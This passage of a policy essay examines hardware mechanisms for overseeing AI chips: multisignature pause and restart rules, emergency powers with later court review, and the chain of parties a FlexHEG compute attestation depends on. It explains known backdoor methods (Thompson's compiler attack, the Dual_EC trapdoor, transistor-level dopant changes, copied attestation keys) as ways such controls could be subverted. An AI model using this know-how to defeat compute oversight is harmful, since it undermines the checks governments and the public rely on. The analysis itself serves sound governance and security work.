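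ZKsync, a blockchain network, has a similar rule for its 12-member security council. Three members can freeze the network for 12 hours, but a seven-day freeze takes nine. Even a 12-hour pause on AI chips could be dangerous for a hospital, so the pause should spare small groups of chips. It would still disrupt large commercial services, some of which might also support hospitals.

### Should restarting take more signatures than stopping?

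A designer who worries mostly about accidents would make it easy to stop the chips and hard to restart them. Suppose two of five keyholders can order a stop and four must approve a restart. Two keyholders could then stop every chip and demand concessions, because the other three couldn't restart them alone.

If a stop takes *a* signatures out of *n* and a restart takes *b*, the keyholders who opposed the stop can always undo it only when

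a + b ≤ n

With five keyholders, a rule that any two can order a stop and any three can order a restart satisfies this requirement. But three keyholders who underestimate a danger can immediately overrule the two who understand it. A minimum pause of a day would give the two some time to persuade the others.

Arbitrum, another blockchain network, separates the power to freeze money from the power to release it. In an emergency, any nine of the 12 members of its elected security council can act without a general vote. In April 2026, thieves stole about $290 million in cryptocurrency from a service called KelpDAO and left some of it on Arbitrum. A little over two days after the theft, the council moved about $71 million from the thieves' address to one that only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance could unlock.

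Nine council members agreed on an unprecedented and technically difficult step in two days, though they could not reach most of the money. Two days would be fast enough for most training runs but not for an attack that spreads in hours. The council also showed that it could take money from one chosen account on a network that many users considered decentralised. The victims presumably welcomed that, but a newspaper worried about its chips would not want its overseers to be able to single it out in the same way.

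### Refusing to sign as a weapon

Chips can also stop by default when signatures cease, as in Buterin's hardware pause, but they may not stop quickly. If the keyholders decide at a random moment to stop signing, the chips will keep running for half the renewal period on average. That is three and a half days with weekly signatures and about six weeks with quarterly ones. Requiring hourly signatures would stop the chips fast enough for almost any emergency, but if each renewal had a 0.1% chance of failing, every chip would stop by accident about nine times a year.

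FlexHEG's expiring updates have the same weakness. Any approver can also veto a new rule, although Aarne and Petrie would let perhaps a majority extend the current rules, so that no single approver can extract concessions by threatening to block an extension for the world's chips.

That solves much of the hostage problem but makes an emergency stop difficult. Suppose two of five approvers discover that a new training method is dangerous. They can't ban it without the other three, and they can't let the current rules expire if those three keep extending them. FlexHEG would need a separate pause power. Before any emergency, all five approvers could sign a rule that lets any two of them order a 24-hour pause. Any ratchet on the rules would need an exception for this power.

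Even that wouldn't help if one side had built its own off-switch. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each make the tamper-proof enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want the other's enclosures to be hard to open. They advise against doing the same with guarantee processors, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict its rival's chips.

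### Can a court review come afterwards?

Since 1978, American surveillance law has allowed officials to act first and ask a court later in an emergency. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the Attorney General can approve wiretapping before a judge has seen an application, but must tell a judge of the surveillance court at once and file the application within seven days. Without a court order by then, the surveillance has to stop, and the government generally can't use what it collected.

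The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (July 2026) is a bill that would require advanced AI developers to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown. The company would have to go to court to challenge the order, instead of the government having to go to court to keep its power. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, a company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, would get an answer within five days, and could seek court review within 60 days. Fines for disobeying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day.

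A company that depends on the government's goodwill might never sue, so the surveillance rule is the better template. If it had applied, Commerce would have had to file by June 19, and a judge could have asked why other models with the same abilities were still online. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. It would add mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a right for Congress to override the decision. The override is the weakest of these because the president could normally veto it. Having the order expire unless Congress extends it would avoid that problem.

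Court review works less well for shutdowns than for wiretaps. A judge can keep an illegal recording out of a trial but can't restore the time a business lost to a shutdown. The law could require the government to compensate companies for unjustified shutdowns, which would also make officials think harder before ordering one. Judges may also be reluctant to overrule officials who warn of a catastrophe, especially when much of the evidence is secret.

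### How long do declared emergencies last?

Critics of emergency powers object that governments tend to keep them, and the history of the surveillance law gives some support for this. Congress extended the law's deadline for going to court from the original 24 hours to 72 hours in 2001, and to seven days in 2008. Attorneys General used the emergency procedure 47 times in the 23 years before the September 2001 attacks, and more than 170 times in 2002.

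National emergencies can last for decades. Under a 1976 US law, they expire after a year unless the president renews them, which requires no one else's approval. The emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 is still in force 47 years later, as are dozens of others. This shows that an expiry date has little effect when the person holding the power can extend it. Most of the long-running emergencies support sanctions on foreigners, though, so they aren't evidence that presidents usually keep emergency powers over people at home.

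Outside approval isn't always enough either. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015. It was supposed to last 12 days, but parliament extended it six times. It ended after almost two years, once a new law had made several of the emergency powers permanent.

Canada's government gave up its emergency powers much faster in 2022. It invoked them against truckers blockading Ottawa and several border crossings, under a law that requires both houses of Parliament to confirm an emergency and a public inquiry to follow. The government revoked the emergency after nine days, while the Senate was still debating it. Although the emergency was short, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that invoking the powers had been unlawful.

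In the Anthropic case, the government continued to influence releases after the formal order ended, 18 days after it began. By August the administration had reportedly finished its voluntary framework for vetting new models, but in October Conner (2026) observed in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still not public.

A pause enforced by hardware could be harder to prolong than one declared by law, because the chips would restart without anyone having to vote. Keeping them paused could also require more signatures over time, such as three of five keyholders for the first week, four for the next three weeks and all five after that. Three hostile keyholders could then stop the chips for only a week. But if the danger were real and lasted a year, one keyholder whose companies were losing money could end the pause after a month by refusing to sign.

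## Do these designs remove the need for trust or move it?

A system could pass all six decentralist tests on paper and still fail if chips that are supposed to require five signatures secretly accept one. Keyholders, chip owners and regulators can't see inside a processor, so they depend on the people who designed, built and programmed it.

### Who stands behind one verified claim?

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could use FlexHEG hardware to back up a claim that a training run took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The guarantee processor beside each AI chip counts the operations behind every intermediate result and attaches a "receipt" with the count to that result. When another chip uses the result, that chip's guarantee processor adds to the count and passes the receipt on. By the end of the run, the receipts trace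 back to the model's random starting values, and their total is the compute that went into the finished model.

A guarantee processor signs the statement "below 10²⁶ FLOP". The regulator checks the signature, the firmware hash, and a certificate showing that the signing key belongs to a genuine device. The regulator doesn't have to take the developer's word for anything, but must rely on at least eight other parties.

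| Party | What a betrayal or mistake would allow | Who could detect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip designer | A hidden circuit that miscounts or obeys a secret command | Outside reviewers, if the design is public |
| Factory | Chips that differ from the approved design | Laboratories that take sample chips apart |
| Whoever installs the keys | False claims signed with copied keys, without any chip | Hardly anyone, unless a claim contradicts other records |
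| Maker of the enclosure | A way to reach the keys without setting off the alarm | Researchers who attack sample devices |
| Firmware reviewers | Code that gives wrong totals or leaks data | Anyone who reads and rebuilds the code |
| Certificate issuer | Fake devices that pass as genuine | Anyone, if all certificates have to appear in a public log |
| Keyholders | An update that adds surveillance or an off-switch | Chip owners, if chips accept only public updates |
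| Rule-writers | An abusive rule, or a limit that misses the real danger | Anyone, if the rules are public |

A zero-knowledge proof would remove several of these parties, but proofs are still far too slow for a whole frontier training run.

Gloria Z (2026) writes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, an essay from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the keys are the hardest part to accept. AMD, Intel and Nvidia generate and certify the keys for their own processors. Anyone who copied one of these keys, or could get a new one certified, could sign a report about any program. A partial remedy is a physically unclonable function, which derives a chip's key from tiny random differences in its circuits, so nobody has to install it. But someone at the factory would still have to record which public keys belong to genuine chips.

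One company can also fill several of these roles. Nvidia designs its chips, writes their firmware, installs their keys and issues the certificates, so a government that could put enough pressure on Nvidia would control half the roles in the table.

Honest people can break the chain by accident. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's design for private AI, which relies on trusted execution environments, and stressed the danger of leaving something important out of the hash. If the FLOP counter's settings file were accidentally left out, someone could edit it to make the counter ignore half the chips, and the regulator would still see the approved hash.

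Today attestation covers some processors and network chips but not whole data centres. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) proposes combining these attestations and adding tamper-evident cameras and verifiable controls on who can enter. That would make it harder to tamper with the machines without detection, but the regulator would also have to trust the makers of the cameras and entry controls.

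### Why isn't it enough to read the source code?

Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, explained the problem in a lecture on receiving the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described an attack through the compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the machine code a computer runs. It had three steps:

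1. Thompson altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would open any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this.
2. Thompson then made the compiler recognise its own source code too. Whenever it compiled a new version of itself, it inserted both alterations.
3. After compiling this version once, Thompson could delete the alterations from the source code. The source of both programs was now clean, but every new compiler would still add the secret password.

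Thompson's moral was that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." The same trick would work in other programs that process code. Thompson thought it would be almost impossible to detect in microcode, the lowest-level instructions inside a processor.

To guard against bad firmware, governments that share the power to approve updates are supposed to build the firmware from its source code and check that their hashes match. But if they all use the same compromised compiler, they will all build the same compromised firmware, and the hashes will still match.

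David A. Wheeler described a remedy in a 2009 dissertation. A government that suspects compiler A and has its source code can compile that source with an unrelated compiler, B. This produces a new compiler that should behave exactly like A, although its machine code looks different. The government then uses the new compiler to compile A's source again. If A contains only what its source specifies, and compilation always gives the same output for the same input, the result will match A bit for bit. Hidden code in A will make the result differ.

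The test fails if compiler B contains the same trick, so a government would want B to come from a rival country, or to be old enough that nobody could have prepared it for this purpose. The test also relies on being run on a computer that has not been tampered with.

### What do the hardware remedies cost?

Open designs are the most obvious way to make hardware easier to trust. OpenTitan and Caliptra are public designs for a root of trust, the small part of a chip that protects its keys and checks the first software it loads. Anyone can look for flaws in them, whereas the Clipper chip's encryption method was classified. Some Chromebooks already use an open root of trust.

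Aarne and Petrie expect a slower, open process to produce more secure chips than a commercial one, because chipmakers are in a hurry and most buyers can't judge security. IFP, a US think tank, proposes a publicly backed programme of about $30 million over three years to produce a mature prototype that industry could then finish. That sum is trivial for an industry that spends close to $1 trillion a year. The main drawback is the delay, because three years is a long time in AI.

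A public design doesn't show whether the factory followed it. Aarne and Petrie therefore want inspectors and cameras in the factories, and independent laboratories to test every guarantee processor. The processors sent to each laboratory and the devices sent to each customer would be chosen at random, so that an attacker couldn't steer a bad batch to a particular victim. Laboratories would also examine about one in 1,000 finished devices much more closely, including by taking detailed images of the chip.

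If a factory compromised 1,000 devices, this sampling would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of picking at least one. For 5,000 devices the chance is over 99%, which is probably good enough against someone who wants to hide a large training run. But Aarne and Petrie point out that stealing a powerful model might take only one compromised device, and the chance of picking that one is 0.1%.

Even a laboratory that picks the right chip may miss the change. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed how a factory could weaken a chip's random-number generator by changing only the chemical treatment of a few transistors. The alteration added no wires or transistors, passed the usual tests and didn't show up under an ordinary microscope. Other researchers later detected such changes with an electron microscope. But close inspection usually destroys the chip, so it can't be used on chips that are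 meant to go into service.

Rivals could also design the hardware together and justify each choice to one another. Joint design makes the most sense for the tamper-resistant enclosure, because engineers cannot mathematically prove that a physical barrier is secure, as they sometimes can for software or a circuit's logic. The process would probably be slow, and each side would have to reveal to its rivals some of what it knows about breaking into hardware.

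The most expensive remedy is a pair of guarantee processors, one from each of two opposing blocs, which must agree with each other. In Aarne and Petrie's example, this would add $1,500 to the cost of a $30,000 chip. A country outside both blocs could trust the device if it didn't expect the blocs to collude. But both processors follow the same specification, so they would still agree if the specification were flawed.

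### Dual_EC: a back door in a public standard

Encryption software needs secret numbers that outsiders can't predict. In 2006, NIST, the US standards agency, approved a method for generating them called Dual_EC. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, reconstruct how the method worked and how it became a standard.

The method uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but nobody has a practical way to work out the number from the result. At each step the generator holds a secret number, s. It takes its output from s × Q and its next secret number from s × P.

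Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = d × Q. That person can take one output and multiply it by d:

d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

This gives the attacker the next secret number, which is enough to predict every later output. The generator leaves 16 bits out of each output, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities. Bernstein, Lange and other researchers tested this by substituting points for which they knew d. Using a cluster of 16 processors, they broke an encrypted connection that relied on one commercial software library in under three seconds.

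The NSA supplied the official points for Dual_EC. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked where one of them, Q, came from. Don Johnson, who had presented Dual_EC at a NIST workshop, replied that Q was essentially the public key for some random private key. That private key would be the secret needed for the back door. Johnson added that the NSA had rejected a safer way of choosing Q, and that he was not allowed to discuss the idea publicly.

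Kelsey was poorly placed to object. In a draft of the standard, he called the mathematics "the limit of my competence" and asked for someone, perhaps from the NSA, to check it. When the standards committee learned of the possible back door in 2005, the NSA said it had generated the points in a secure, classified way. NIST then explained how users could choose their own points, but advised them not to and denied certification to products that used their own.

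Two Microsoft researchers made the problem public in August 2007, but NIST kept the standard. It dropped Dual_EC only after newspapers reported in September 2013, citing leaked NSA documents, that the NSA had engineered the weakness. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. Nobody has published d, so there is still no direct proof, but the circumstantial evidence is very strong.

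### The seeds that turned out to be timestamps

In 2000 NIST published a set of standard elliptic curves that now protect much of the web. Each depends on a seed, a number that goes through a hash function to produce part of the curve's equation. The NSA supplied the seeds without explaining how it chose them. The hash stops a designer from picking a weak curve directly, but a designer who knew of a secret class of weak curves could keep trying seeds until one produced a curve in that class.

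Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best-known story about where the seeds came from. Jerry Solinas of the NSA is said to have hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023) continues the story, in which Solinas tried to reconstruct the seeds to show that they were harmless but had forgotten the words.

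The story was wrong. In October 2026, Anthropic's model Claude traced the seeds to drand48, an ordinary random-number generator that someone had started from a computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this with a separate program. For example, if the generator starts from the clock time 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, its 1,842nd candidate is the seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves.

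The same process produces about twice as many acceptable seeds as the NSA published. In the P-256 run, for example, candidate 876 also passes every known test, and nobody knows why the NSA skipped it.

Valsorda shows that this hardly matters. Even if the NSA could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998 as the starting time, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had only about a billion (2³⁰) seeds to choose from. The method Bernstein and Lange had described for planting a weak curve relied on a choice of about 2⁷⁰ seeds, a trillion times as many.

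### What should designers write down?

For years, outsiders could see little difference between the two cases. In each, the NSA had supplied unexplained numbers for a public standard, and people who trusted the agency had no way to convince those who didn't. Saving one file in 1997, with the program and its starting times, would have been enough to show how the seeds were made. Instead, people had only an account from memory, which led them to search for a sentence that had never existed.

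Designers of oversight hardware should therefore document every choice when they make it, including the options they rejected and who argued for each. When a number is meant to be arbitrary, they should publish a procedure for choosing it that anyone can rerun.

Rivals could generate such a number together. Each of five governments would pick a random number and publish its hash. Once all five hashes were public, the governments would reveal their numbers, and the standard would use the hash of the five numbers combined. No government could steer the result by changing its number after seeing the others. The last to reveal could still refuse if it disliked the outcome, but everyone would see the refusal.

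Good records would have exposed the problem with Q, but they can't reveal a circuit that a factory secretly added.

### Does building the capability make abuse cheaper?

Petrie and colleagues concede that governments could use FlexHEG to make mass surveillance and control more efficient, but argue that a determined government could achieve much the same without it by letting only licensed cloud providers buy powerful chips and requiring them to monitor their customers. Aarne and Petrie add that nothing like FlexHEG is likely to happen unless major governments decide that AI is as dangerous as nuclear technology, in which case they would impose some kind of oversight anyway.

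If so, they argue, FlexHEG is the better kind. Chips can enforce a rule themselves, so less information has to leave the data centre. The code is public, and several states have to approve any change. Gloria Z suggests that similar technology could let outsiders verify that a government isn't misusing AI for surveillance.

Critics reply that an existing capability is much easier to abuse than one a government still has to build. A government that orders cloud providers to spy needs help from many employees at many companies, some of whom may refuse, sue or talk to journalists. If the chips can enforce its orders, it may need only a few signatures. The capability also stays in place, so the next government or a thief could use it.

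The Juniper Networks case supports the critics. Juniper's network security devices used Dual_EC with the company's own Q. In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in the devices' software. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, found that the intruders had made the encryption breakable just by replacing a few constants, including Q, because the rest of the back door was already there.

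Juniper had said that a second random-number generator protected its devices from this weakness, but a programming error kept it from running in the default configuration. The 2008 update that introduced Dual_EC also lengthened some random numbers visible to eavesdroppers from 20 bytes to 32, and the attack needs about 26. Checkoway and colleagues know of no security benefit from the longer numbers. Whether or not anyone at Juniper intended it, the devices were open to eavesdropping through Dual_EC years before the company found the unauthorised code.

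Aarne and Petrie's case is convincing for governments that have already decided to control AI chips, because they would otherwise use export orders, firmware or telephone calls to data centres, which offer fewer protections. It is less convincing for governments that haven't decided. IFP wants the hardware developed soon, partly because it would help companies protect their models from theft. If it spread for commercial reasons, a later government could get new powers with a firmware update instead of waiting years for new chips. Because the design is public, any government that controls a chipmaker could also copy it and leave out the other countries' keys.

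One compromise is to build the parts that verify claims and leave out the parts that enforce rules. Aarne and Petrie note that an agreement based on verification gives governments no new power to restrict chips directly. A passive device that copies network traffic can help count computation but cannot stop it. Some danger would remain, because the chip's own firmware might still be able to slow the computation down. The compromise would also give up the ability to stop a reckless developer automatically, which is one of the main reasons for wanting FlexHEG.

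### When is moving trust a gain?

Adding more parties helps only if the system can survive a failure by one of them. Suppose each of the eight parties in the table has an independent 2% chance of betraying its role. If the FLOP claim depends on all eight, there is a 15% chance that at least one has made it unreliable.

Now suppose two opposing blocs each fill every role, and a false claim gets through only if both fail in the same role. The chance of a false claim getting through is then about 0.3%. But this takes 16 parties, and if a failure by any one of them locks the device, the chance of a lockout is 28%. Some roles are also hard to duplicate. Two blocs can each install a key and require both signatures on every claim, but they still have to agree on one set of rules.

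The parties also need a reason to check one another. NIST, the American standards body ANSI and the international body ISO all adopted Dual_EC, and dozens of software libraries offered it, but their approvals weren't independent because everyone relied on the NSA's points. China's regulator, which demanded in 2025 that Nvidia explain whether its chips had backdoors, had a much stronger motive to find one than any of those bodies.

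If a keyholder approves a harmful update, chip owners can find it in a public log and see who signed it. But copying an attestation key leaves no trace, so even a motivated rival can't respond. It therefore makes sense to spend money on splitting up key installation before adding another auditor for the rules.

Whether the change helps someone also depends on whom they fear. A US regulator who doubts a developer's figures is better off relying on Nvidia's hardware, because Nvidia has less to gain from hiding one customer's training run and more to lose if anyone finds out. A Malaysian newspaper that fears Washington is no better off, since American officials can put pressure on Nvidia. A second processor from China would help that newspaper, unless Washington and Beijing both wanted its chips turned off.
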